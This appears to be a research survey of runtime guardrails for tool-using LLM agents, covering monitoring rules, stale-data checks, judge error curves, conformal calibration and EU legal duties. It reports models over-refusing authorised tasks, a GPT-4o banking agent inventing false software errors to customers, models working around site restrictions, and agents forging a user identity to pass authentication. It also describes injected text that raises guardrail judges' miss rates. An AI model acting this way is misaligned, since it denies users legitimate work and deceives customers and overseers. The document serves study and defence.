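A set of general monitoring rules flagged about 70% of successful attacks on AgentDojo, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026).

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five rules in a formal language for describing events over time. Each rule requires prior approval for one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. They tested the rules on recordings of GPT-4o working on AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and office tasks with no defence in place, rather than by running an agent. The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 runs that contained no attack (29.3%).

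The false flags occur because the user in AgentDojo gives one instruction and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve anything. Every transfer of money therefore breaks the rule, whether the user or an attacker asked for it. On banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. On travel tasks, which seldom involve payments or sending data, the rates were 16.5% and 11.1%. The overall figure of 29.3% therefore mostly measures how often harmless tasks in this benchmark include a risky type of action.

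Many agents do ask for permission first. The researchers also examined recordings from τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark that LeanGuard's developers used, and found that in 52.5% of them the user had explicitly given permission before the agent changed anything. The same rules would probably raise fewer false flags on these recordings, though nobody has measured this.

An early version of the software mistook unrelated Slack tools for signs of approval because it looked for the letters "ack" in tool names. Fixing this and a similar error lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3% and raised the share of attacks flagged from 61.6% to 70.1%.

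More specific rules flag fewer harmless runs. The researchers replaced the general rule about money with one that flags a transfer only if the payee hasn't appeared earlier in the account data. On banking tasks, this cut the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but the share of successful attacks flagged also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The 44% is lower than the 79.2% above because it covers one rule instead of five. The harmless-run percentages come from only 25 runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs by all the models in AgentDojo's records, the new rule removed 75 false flags.

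However, attackers could tamper with the extra information. By planting one line that made the attacker's account look like a known payee, the researchers got the new rule to allow 94% of the transfers it had flagged. They fixed this by trusting a payee only if it came from a lookup the agent had actually made, and the number of false flags stayed the same.

The researchers never stopped an agent to see whether it could still finish, so a flag in these tests isn't quite a false block. They call the 29.3% rate "not a deployable operating point" and suggest using the rules to pick runs for human review. That would still be laborious. If one run in a hundred were a successful attack, reviewers would read about 41 harmless runs for each attack.

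### Blocking an action because the data changed

Zheng and colleagues studied a different source of false blocks. Somebody may change a record after an agent reads it but before the agent acts. After the refund agent looks up order 4417, for example, a courier might add a delivery note, which doesn't affect the refund, or a clerk might issue the refund by hand, which would make the agent's refund a duplicate.

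The researchers built 16 operations of this kind on a real database, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting an approved role. They compared three ways of deciding whether an action should still go ahead. The first two columns of results below come from the same scripted tests. The first column covers 1,600 harmless changes per check, and the second covers all 3,520 decisions.

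| The check blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Actions completed safely | Unforeseen hazards caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system-wide change counter has moved | 100% | 29.0% | 3 of 5 |
| The record has a new version number | 80% | 38.1% | 3 of 5 |
| A written safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% | 0 of 5 |

The 80% and 100% figures follow from the design of the test. Of the 1,600 harmless changes, 1,280 altered the record itself and 320 altered something else. The version check blocked every action in the first group and none in the second, so a different mix would have produced a different rate.

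In a second test, sixteen programs wrote to the database at random moments while agents paused for 0.3 seconds before acting. As the harmless share of the changes rose from 10% to 70%, the share of all attempts that the version check wrongly blocked rose from 4.8% to 45.5%. A version check may therefore be tolerable for a record that rarely changes but very disruptive for one that changes often.

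All three checks blocked every unsafe action when the written conditions covered the danger. The last column of the table covers five hazards that the conditions left out, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it. The condition check missed all five, while the two cruder checks caught three of them because those three happened to alter the record.

Checking the actual conditions avoids false blocks but relies on somebody having listed every condition that matters. The shop could compromise by ignoring changes to fields it knows are harmless, such as the delivery note, and rechecking the order after any other change.

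### A simulation with no false blocks

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a guardrail for robots in 1,000 simulated trials. The guardrail allowed all 493 authorised actions and stopped 490 of 507 unauthorised ones.

The lack of false blocks reflects the simulation more than the guardrail. Each action came with a structured description of its permissions and risk level, and the policy clearly defined which actions were allowed. The five methods used for comparison also had no false blocks, including one that used no guardrail. Qin and colleagues attribute the result to the simulation's "well-separated policy boundary" and expect false rejections in real use.

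A badly written rule can also show zero false blocks in a test. The policy that refused John's $500 refund would have had none if the test had used the policy's own code to define what was allowed.

### Agents that refuse legitimate work

A model can refuse authorised work before any guardrail acts. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) counts this as over-refusal if the agent fails a legitimate task by refusing, stopping or avoiding a necessary step when it could still have finished safely. It doesn't count ordinary incompetence unless the record of the run shows that the agent misjudged safety or permission.

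The 4,000 tasks come in groups of four that share the same tools and workflow. Each group has an ordinary task, an authorised task that looks risky, an unauthorised task that looks routine, and an openly harmful task. In one group, an agent refused to publish something it was authorised to publish, then took steps towards publicly harassing someone in response to a request that looked routine.

The researchers tested 17 models and agent set-ups, six of which appear here.

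| Model | Risky-looking authorised tasks completed | Routine-looking unauthorised tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |

The table reports completed tasks, so a failure can mean either that the model refused or that it couldn't do the task. The uncensored Qwen model completed 90.2% of the authorised tasks, so most of the standard version's failures probably came from caution rather than inability. SmolLM3-3B, a very small model, did badly on every kind of task and probably couldn't do the work. Kimi K3 completed twice as many authorised tasks as GPT-5.5 with the same safety score, so GPT-5.5's low completion rate wasn't necessary to reach that score.

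These rates don't describe everyday work, because the researchers designed the tasks to look risky. A language model also simulated the tools and graded the runs.

Yang and colleagues also added GuardAgent, the early system that writes code to check an agent's actions, to four of the models. The share of authorised tasks completed fell from 28.7% to 18.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 38.5% to 26.8% for a small NVIDIA model. It barely changed for Gemini 3.5 Flash and rose slightly for an older Qwen model. Safety on the unauthorised tasks improved for all four, but GPT-5.5 was already at 99.5% and rose only to 99.9%. A company that adds a guardrail to an already cautious model may lose a lot of legitimate work for very little extra safety.

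A guardrail that only blocks calls can't stop an agent from refusing legitimate work. The researchers therefore trained a separate model to rewrite the agent's reasoning just before its next action, steering it away from both forbidden steps and needless refusals. With this model, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the authorised tasks that looked risky, twice as many as before, and its safety score on the matching unauthorised tasks stayed at 99.5%. However, its safety score across all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. The training tasks were built on the same principle as the test, so the method may help less on tasks built differently.

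### When the rules leave no honest answer

Blocking a call doesn't end the run, and the agent may do something unwanted next. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that during tests and internal use, its models had worked around website restrictions instead of stopping (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

An agent may also give a false reason for not helping. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026), a JPMorgan study published in June, describes an incident in a test of a banking agent based on GPT-4o. The agent could give out billing data only after the customer had entered a one-time password. When a tester threatened to end its connection, it replied three times with what looked like a software error message, though no such error had occurred. As soon as the tester mentioned having the password, the agent carried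 on as normal.

To reproduce this, the researchers had GPT-4o play a bank employee, while fixed rules rejected the step the customer needed, such as opening the billing record. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers then removed the agent's honest ways to end the conversation one by one, and used pattern matching and language models to flag replies that blamed an invented obstacle.

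| What the agent could no longer do | Turns | Turns with an invented explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction on honest answers (levels 0–3) | 360 | 0 |
| Share the data it had (level 4) | 60 | 0 |
| Also drop its role, with all data removed (level 5) | 300 | 22 |
| Also cite company policy (level 6) | 30 | 4 |
| Also take back an earlier claim (level 7) | 300 | 100 |

The figures for levels 5 and 7 include eight sessions of 60 turns each. The agent invented explanations in six of them, starting between turn 11 and turn 32. In one reply it blamed a slow hand-off between the customer records and a billing module, although its instructions mentioned no billing module. It invented nothing in the other two sessions, which had the same rules.

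This behaviour was only partly spontaneous, though the researchers describe it as spontaneous. Their instructions allowed plausible explanations at level 2, hinted at the strategy at level 3, and supplied fragments of error messages for the agent to complete at level 7. Still, the agent invented nothing in response to the hints alone while it could answer honestly. The zero at level 4 somewhat understates the behaviour, since the agent had already begun to cite "audit restrictions" that weren't in its instructions.

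Rodríguez and colleagues also tried to correct the agent by giving it the right billing data. The agent used the data if it hadn't yet made anything up, but ignored it after making up several things. They ran each of the six versions of this test only once, so the pattern needs confirming. The study also covers only one model, from 2024, and real customers would rarely argue with a bank for 60 turns.

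A company could still create similar conditions by accident. Suppose a guardrail wrongly blocks the kettle refund, and the shop has instructed the agent to stay in role, never discuss its rules and never send customers elsewhere. The agent may then tell the customer that the payment system is down. This would mislead the customer and hide the false block from the shop, whose staff would record a technical fault and look for an outage.

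In the study, the agent playing a compliance officer invented no explanations at level 5, apparently because its formal role let it say that it wasn't authorised to comment, but it did invent them at level 7. As a remedy, Rodríguez and colleagues propose training models to admit when internal constraints prevent them from helping. They also suggest checking before each reply whether the agent's rules can all be satisfied at once, and handing the conversation to a person if they can't. They haven't tested either idea.

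### Denial messages that help an agent replan

The wording of a denial can change what the agent does next. Zheng and colleagues tested this with four small open models in 1,839 cases where a change to the data had made the proposed action unsafe. Every block was correct, so the agent shouldn't have retried the action.

| What the message told the agent | Agents that tried the action again |
|---|---|
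| The record changed, with a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
| The record changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A safety condition failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, with its current value | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from supplying current data and telling the models that a condition had failed. Naming the condition improved results by a further 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as the smallest difference that would matter. The models varied widely. With current data but no mention of a failed condition, Llama-3.2-3B still tried again in 86.7% of cases, while Qwen3-4B did so in 1.2%. Larger models might need less explanation.

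The guardrail would have stopped the repeated attempts anyway, so a better message mainly saves time and computation. The experiment doesn't show whether a better message helps an agent finish legitimate work after a false block.

For the shop, a useful denial message would state that the $600 refund exceeds the $60 paid for order 4417, so the agent could correct the amount. With a bare refusal, the agent can't tell whether the problem is the amount, the order or the customer. If no refund is permitted, the message should state that and instruct the agent to pass the case to staff, so the agent can also give the customer an accurate answer.

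The agent may repeat a detailed denial message to whoever is asking, and Rodríguez and colleagues warn that an attacker could work out hidden rules by collecting refusals. The shop should therefore write these messages on the assumption that customers will read them.

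## What are the theoretical limits of a guardrail?

A guardrail can enforce a rule perfectly only if it has the relevant facts and every violation happens at a definite step that it can block. If it has to judge meaning instead, the information available to it sets a minimum on its errors. Ray proves both limits, and also that recordings of an agent working without a guardrail can't show how well the agent will work with one.

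Ray's running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for a user under three rules:

- Never email personal data to anyone who isn't on the approved list.
- Never transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day.
- Send nothing after the user withdraws access.

Ordinary software can check the second and third rules exactly if it has a reliable clock and a record of earlier actions. The first rule needs a judge because it depends on whether an email contains personal data.

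### Rules that no check can enforce

Ray requires a perfect guardrail to stop every violation and never block or change anything in a run that obeys the rule. It must also decide before each action, because nobody can take back an email or a payment.

Only "safety properties" can meet these requirements. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite step and no later step can undo it. The daily cap is a safety property. If the cap is $1,000 and the assistant has already sent someone $900 that day, another $200 would break the rule immediately, so the guardrail can allow every step before that transfer and then block the transfer.

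A guardrail can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed". If it allows a payment that is never confirmed, the assistant has broken the rule, but at no particular moment, because the confirmation could always have come later. If it blocks the payment, it may be stopping one that the payee would have confirmed. A more capable guardrail wouldn't help, because the right decision depends on what happens after it is made.

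This builds on older work in computer security. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proved that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, showed that a monitor can enforce more if it can hold actions back. For example, it could tell the program that a payment had gone through, hold the payment in a queue, and release it once the confirmation arrived. However, the paper notes that this fails if the action needs a response from outside. For example, a monitor can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply.

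Adding a deadline doesn't solve the problem either. If confirmation must arrive within 24 hours, a violation happens at a definite moment, so the rule becomes a safety property. But Basin, Jugé and colleagues show in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* that a monitor still can't enforce the deadline, because it can't stop time from passing. A company that needs the guarantee should require confirmation before the payment, or have the payment system hold the money until the confirmation comes.

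A monitor also cannot enforce rules that concern more than one run. An agent's replies leak a secret if they would have been different had the secret been different, and a monitor cannot determine that from a single run. It can enforce a stricter rule instead. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending anything after it has read a file. This prevents leaks from files but also blocks harmless messages.

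Guardrails that read an agent's output face a related limit. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that if a model can produce any text, a perfect filter for its output exists only if some algorithm can decide for every text whether the policy forbids it. For some policies, no such algorithm exists. Suppose an agent writes a script that runs a calculation and deletes the customer database if the calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it finishes, so no filter can always tell from a script's text whether it will delete the database.

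The task is much easier for a monitor that checks the script as it runs. If it can observe every operation and stop any of them, it only has to block the delete command when the script issues it. This is a good argument for checking actions as well as text. Checking operations doesn't help if the harm lies in the content of a file the script writes, because the monitor has to judge that content before letting anyone use it.

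This theorem has limited practical importance because it sets no minimum on how often a filter makes mistakes in ordinary use. It also doesn't apply to a model with a maximum output length. Such a model has a finite number of possible outputs, so a perfect filter exists in principle, although it may be impractical to build.

Exact enforcement also depends on the facts the rule uses. The payee rule Kekatos and colleagues tested was exact, but one planted line in the account data was enough to make it give the wrong result.

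### Rules that software can't fully analyse

A rule can be perfectly enforceable and still contain a mistake, such as a condition that never applies. Ray proves that in some rule languages no program can always detect such mistakes before anyone relies on the rule.

Once a rule language has two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero, no general method can tell whether a given rule will ever block anything. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so an author could write a rule that blocks an action only when the imitated program finishes. Checking whether that rule ever blocks anything would require knowing whether the program finishes, which is Turing's halting problem. Enforcing the rule is still easy, because the guardrail only has to update two counters at each step.

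Spending caps don't need all this power. Ray describes a restricted language in which counters only go up and rules compare each one with fixed numbers. Two simplifications make it possible to analyse:

1. Once a total has passed its cap, the exact amount makes no difference, so the analysis can treat all higher totals as the same.
2. One recipient's total doesn't affect another's. If any recipient can trigger the rule, a single recipient can do so alone, and the analysis needs to consider only one.

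This leaves a finite number of cases, possibly a very large one, which a program can search without storing them all. This language can express both the assistant's daily cap and its rule about withdrawn access. AWS's tools can analyse Cedar policies but not Dogwood's conditions about earlier calls. Ray's result suggests that at least some conditions of that kind could be analysed.

Somebody may be able to prove that a particular policy is sound even if it is written in a language that no program can fully analyse. Sistla and colleagues have a language model try to prove that a Tether policy has the intended effect over runs of any length, or find a possible counterexample. The proof checker Lean then verifies any proof. An author could easily overlook a mistake in their benchmark policy, which has 24 rules plus long lists of exceptions.

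### The fewest false blocks a judge can achieve

To enforce the rule about personal data, the guardrail blocks emails that a judge scores above a threshold. Plotting the miss rate against the false-block rate at every threshold gives an error curve, usually called an ROC curve.

Ray uses a classic result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to find the best possible curve. Let x be everything the judge can observe about an email. For any tolerated miss rate, the guardrail blocks the fewest legitimate emails if it blocks those with the highest ratio

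P(x | violation) / P(x | no violation)

No other way of using the same information does better, whether it involves a cleverer prompt or several judges voting.

Ray checks this with a simulated judge whose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for legitimate actions and 2.5 for violations. At a threshold t, the miss rate is Φ(t − 2.5) and the false-block rate is 1 − Φ(t), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. These formulas give the following minimums.

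| Miss rate | Fewest possible false blocks |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |

This simulated judge scores a random violation above a random legitimate action 96% of the time, but a company that wanted to miss only 1% of violations would have to block 43% of legitimate actions. Ray therefore advises developers to set limits on both error rates instead of quoting the ranking score. The judge would not meet Ray's example limits of 5% for missed violations and 10% for wrongly blocked actions.

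Real judges did worse when Ray had 23 models score 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. Their ranking scores ranged from 66% to 86%, and larger models weren't consistently better. Ray gave the models only the instructions, without the conversation or tool results a guardrail would normally have, so they might do better in practice.

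Better information can improve the curve, but only if the judge can use it. In another test, Ray showed a judge 123 tool calls, each twice with the same wording. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, so nobody had authorised it. The two versions would look identical to a judge that saw only the call. Given the context, a 7-billion-parameter model ranked the unauthorised version as riskier 97% of the time, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 56%, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model did no better than chance.

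A score can also fail to measure whether the user authorised an action. Some guardrails estimate how much a proposed action depends on outside text compared with the user's request. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested such a score on 24 sets of matched cases. In one example, a user authorises the same transfer to Alice in two versions, but her account number comes from the user in one and from a legitimate lookup in the other. In all 24 sets, the lookup made the authorised action look more like an attack. With a threshold lenient enough to flag none of the authorised actions, the score caught only 25% or 38% of the unauthorised ones, depending on the model that computed it.

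Where a guardrail falls on the curve depends on the violations it encounters. Llama Guard 3, which looks for harmful content, missed 46% of the AgentDojo injections, about three times its miss rate on the violations in Ray's hand-made set of 60 tool calls. The test included only 35 injections, so the true miss rate for similar injections could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 62%.

### How misses add up over a task

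Misses add up over a long task, just as false blocks do. If an agent proposes H actions, a share q of them are violations, and the judge misses a share β of violations, then the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − qβ)^H

For example, suppose a task has 20 actions, 10% of proposed actions are violations and the judge misses 5% of those violations. Then qβ is 0.005, and the chance that at least one violation gets past the judge is 1 − 0.995^20, or 9.5%.

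The formula assumes that each proposal has the same chance of being a violation, whatever came before. It also assumes that the judge's errors are independent, that the threshold stays the same, and that a block doesn't affect later proposals. If errors cluster in a few tasks, fewer tasks will include a miss. Whether or not errors are independent, the chance of a miss in a task can't exceed Hqβ, which is 10% here, as long as each proposal has the same 0.5% chance of being a missed violation. If an attacker controls the agent and every proposal is a violation, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

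A judge therefore needs a very low miss rate on long tasks. To keep violations out of 99% of these 20-action tasks, the judge could miss only about 0.5% of violations. At that miss rate, Ray's simulated judge would have to block 53% of legitimate actions.

### What calibration can guarantee

Operators don't know a judge's true error curve, but they can estimate a threshold from examples. Ray uses a method called conformal risk control, which can guarantee a limit on missed violations without assuming anything about the shape of the curve. For a task with H actions and a tolerated risk δ, it works as follows:

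1. Collect n violations and have the judge score them.
2. Calculate (n + 1)δ / H and round down to a whole number k.
3. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and block everything that scores at least that much.
4. If k is 0, block everything.

Step 4 keeps the guarantee valid but makes the guardrail useless, because it blocks everything. This happened to all 23 judges at the strictest target, a 5% miss rate for single actions. Ray used 17 of the 35 AgentDojo violations to set the threshold and the rest to test it. With 17 examples, the calculation gives 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, which rounds down to 0. Avoiding this would take at least 19 examples for single actions and 399 for a 20-action task. Ray also proves a version of the guarantee that avoids dividing by H by calibrating on whole tasks, but it needs recordings of complete tasks that resemble future ones.

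Looser targets didn't help much. With a 10% target, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate instructions. With a 20% target it missed 14%, but the sample was so small that the true rate could be as high as 26%. On the 60 hand-made tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did far better, missing 6% of violations at the 10% target and blocking only 3% of legitimate calls. The usefulness of the guarantee therefore depends heavily on how well the judge separates violations from legitimate requests.

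The guarantee holds only on average, across many possible calibrations and tasks, and only if future violations resemble the examples. An attacker can deliberately make violations that differ from them. Even harmless changes can disrupt a guardrail's error rates, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger found when they rewrote tool calls as shell commands.

Ray tested this by adding the same short text to what the judge read for each of the 35 violations, without changing the violation itself. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges, including Gemma 2, which went from 23% to 80%. The changes for the other three could be due to chance, and two of those, both Claude models, missed slightly fewer violations than before. The test used only one text, chosen in advance, so an attacker who tried several might raise the miss rate further.

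If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η at any threshold, the guaranteed limit on risk over H actions rises from δ to δ + Hη. An operator can compensate by calibrating to a stricter target only if η is less than δ / H. For a 5% risk over 20 actions, η would have to be below 0.25 percentage points. The smallest of the eight increases was 80 times that, so stricter calibration wouldn't restore the guarantee for those judges. The added text doesn't affect the spending cap or the rule about withdrawn access, because the software that checks them never reads it.

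### Blocking changes what the agent does next

Testing a guardrail on recordings of past tasks, like running a log-only trial, doesn't show how the agent would have reacted to a block. Ray proves that this missing information can matter even when the recordings are unlimited and the judge's error curve is known exactly.

The proof uses two imaginary agents that each take two steps, and a judge that gives every proposal the same score. Each agent's first proposal is a violation 10% of the time. If the guardrail allows it, both agents propose something harmless next, so their recordings look the same. If the guardrail blocks it, agent A still proposes something harmless, but half of agent B's second proposals are violations.

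A company that tolerates no violations has to block both agents' first proposals, because the judge can't tell which ones are violations. It can then allow agent A's second proposal but has to block agent B's. On average, it blocks 0.9 legitimate proposals per run for agent A and 1.4 for agent B. Nobody could have predicted this difference from recordings in which nothing was blocked.

Ray then ran a real agent with a guardrail, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and office tasks under indirect prompt injection attacks. A Qwen judge scored each tool call before it ran. Each set-up covered 949 runs.

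| | No guardrail | 3-billion-parameter judge | 7-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Successful attacks | 4.7% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Tasks completed | 25% | 18% | 24% |

The smaller judge blocked nearly all the attacks, but mostly because it blocked nearly everything. The two judges used different thresholds, so the table doesn't show that smaller judges are safer. The larger judge's effect on attacks could be due to chance.

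The office tasks show most clearly how a guardrail can interfere with useful work. No attack succeeded in those 560 runs even without a guardrail, but the smaller judge blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26% to 16%. In the other 389 runs, it reduced successful attacks from 11.6% to 1.0%. The agent was weak to begin with, so these figures may not apply to the much stronger models that companies use now.

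To look for changes in behaviour, Ray repeated those 389 runs and compared each one with and without the smaller judge. The attack succeeded only without the guardrail in 34 pairs and only with it in five. Ray takes these five as proof that a block can steer an agent into a different attack. That is plausible, but some of them may be ordinary variation between runs, since the number of successful attacks without any guardrail also fell from 45 to 38 when Ray repeated the runs.

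A judge's score on a fixed test was also a poor guide to its effect on a working agent. None of the other 22 judges was significantly better than Gemma 2 on the 132 instructions. But when Ray used Gemma 2 as a guardrail on banking and Slack tasks, none of the three thresholds significantly reduced successful attacks. At one threshold, Gemma 2 blocked 35% of calls on banking tasks and lowered task completion from 41% to 33%, while successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144.

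Other experiments show that an operator who counts only blocks will miss whether the agent went on to complete the user's task. Ahad and colleagues ran an agent with AttriGuard, a guardrail against prompt injection, on 14 tasks. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also wrongly blocked nine authorised actions, and the user did not get the intended result in any of those runs.

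A block can also affect the guardrail itself. In the tested version of AttriGuard, some blocks caused the software to skip its usual check on the next set of calls. Of 168 sensitive calls made with the guardrail on, 18 ran unchecked, and two of those carried out the unauthorised action. This is a fault in one implementation, but a test on recordings would be unlikely to find it.

When a guardrail blocks an action, the agent may also give up too easily or keep looking for a way around the block. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports that 55 of 300 guarded runs of a coding agent lost useful work, mainly because the agent abandoned a task it could still have finished safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agents that find another unsafe route after a block or invent a user's identity to pass an authentication check. But blocking can also help an agent succeed. On a benchmark in *Reason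 Less, Verify More* (2026), fixed checks raised task success by stopping actions that would have damaged the records beyond repair.

The main exception to Ray's third limit is a guardrail that ends the run as soon as it finds a violation. *SafeMCP* (2026) argues that recordings are enough to test such a guardrail, because the run matches the recording up to the block and nothing happens afterwards. However, in *ToolSafe*'s tests, ending the run when an attack was detected noticeably reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed, while returning the guardrail's verdict to the agent helped it finish them safely.

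If the agent continues after a block, the guardrail can use its earlier blocks to judge later proposals. Ray works through a small model in which a blocked agent tries once more. The second proposal always gets a low risk score, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the first one scored high and 2% of the time if the first one scored low. With the risk of a violation held to 5%, a guardrail that takes the first score into account blocks an average of 0.55 legitimate proposals per run, compared with 1.14 for one that applies the same threshold to both proposals.

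## Do guardrails make an organisation compliant?

Guardrails can help an organisation obey the law, but it can still break the law with every guardrail on. "Compliant" can mean that a control is on, that the agent follows the organisation's own rules, or that the organisation meets its legal duties.

Suppose the shop sells kettles in Britain, and its refund policy gives customers 14 days to report a fault. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 generally gives them 30 days to return faulty goods for a full refund. The shop's guardrail enforces the 14-day limit and a $500 cap.

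| What happens | Guardrail on? | Shop's rules followed? | Consumer law followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer reports a cracked $60 kettle on day 5, and the agent refunds $60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent refunds $400 for the same kettle | Yes | No | Probably |
| The customer reports the crack on day 20, and the guardrail blocks the refund | Yes | Yes | No |

The $400 refund breaks the shop's rule against refunding more than the price paid, but it gives the customer no reason to complain. On day 20 every control works as designed, but the customer loses a refund that the law guarantees. A more reliable guardrail would refuse more of these customers. A dashboard like Microsoft's, which checks whether the required controls are in place, would probably show no problem in any of the three cases.

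### Who answers for a mistake?

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for its agent's actions just as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. One of the guidance's examples is an agent that handles refunds. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate customers.

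If a vendor's filter wrongly blocks a refund, the shop still owes the customer the money. Whether it can recover any costs from the vendor depends on their contract. If the filter lets through an excessive refund, the shop loses money. If it lets through a reply that reveals another customer's address, that customer is harmed, and EU data protection law (the GDPR) holds the "controller" responsible, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. *Agentic artificial intelligence*, published in February 2026 by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), confirms that using an agent doesn't change this.

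The person who approves the agent's actions may be blamed when those actions go wrong. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a legal scholar's warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", who absorbs responsibility for failures they couldn't realistically prevent. A clerk who has a few seconds to review each refund is in that position.

The CMA recommends that someone with appropriate experience regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers and check that its decisions reflect the reason for each request and the correct time limits and amounts. Such a review could reveal that the 14-day rule is unlawful, which the guardrail's error rates wouldn't show because a block on day 20 counts as correct.

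### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets duties according to a system's purpose and distinguishes between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a customer-service agent that processes refunds falls under the Act's transparency rules, which require telling people they are dealing with AI. The agent becomes "high-risk", which brings many more duties, only if it feeds into decisions about matters such as credit or insurance.

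A small change to a policy can therefore have large legal consequences. If the shop adds a permit that lets the agent decide who may pay in instalments, the agent may be assessing creditworthiness. The shop may also take on the duties of a provider because it has changed the agent's purpose.

An amendment in July postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, so some older papers give an outdated start date of August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. National Law Review cites employment and credit assessment as examples of these uses. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. The transparency rules have applied since August 2, 2026.

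Three articles of the high-risk rules matter most for guardrails. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a system to be able to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. *Article 14* requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties, several of which appear below.

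| Duty | What a runtime check can do |
|---|---|
| Use the system according to its instructions | **Support:** block uses that the provider has ruled out |
| Let people intervene or stop the system | **Support:** pause a call until someone approves it, or end the run |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | **Support:** check that the conversation contains a notice |
| Keep logs for at least six months | **Support:** produce part of the log |
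| Have competent people oversee the system | **Document:** record who approved a call and how long they took |
| Report serious incidents immediately | **Document:** preserve the evidence |
| Train the overseers and give them authority | **Nothing** |
| Tell workers before using the system at their workplace | **Nothing** |

The Act also requires providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, to support their staff's AI literacy. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), this duty has changed slightly but still applies. Runtime guardrails cannot fulfil it because they do not train staff.

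The clearest legal argument for guardrails is based on the Act's security requirement that high-risk systems resist outsiders' attempts to misuse them. Nannini and colleagues argue that an instruction in the system prompt can't satisfy this requirement, so the limits have to operate outside the model. An agent that summarises email, for example, should have a connection that can only read messages. This is their interpretation of the law, and the official standard on the subject was still a working draft when they wrote.

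### Can a policy count as human oversight?

People may be unable to supervise an agent in the way the Act envisages. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises Article 14 for assuming that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and that someone can halt or reverse its actions. An agent may make dozens of calls in a minute, too many for a person to follow, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed.

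*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes adding advance oversight, in which people set limits before the agent runs and inspect the results afterwards. Writing a guardrail's policy would then be a form of human oversight, and the paper suggests that it could count as a deployer's duty under Article 26. That is plausible, but writing a policy would not be enough on its own, because Article 14 also requires that overseers can disregard or reverse the system's output "in any particular situation".

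A guardrail that asks for approval gives people that chance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that when a person approves or rejects a proposed action and the decision is logged, this is exactly the oversight the Act envisions. That seems too generous, because most testers in Anthropic's study of approval prompts let a plainly dangerous command through, and a log would have recorded each of their decisions as a human approval.

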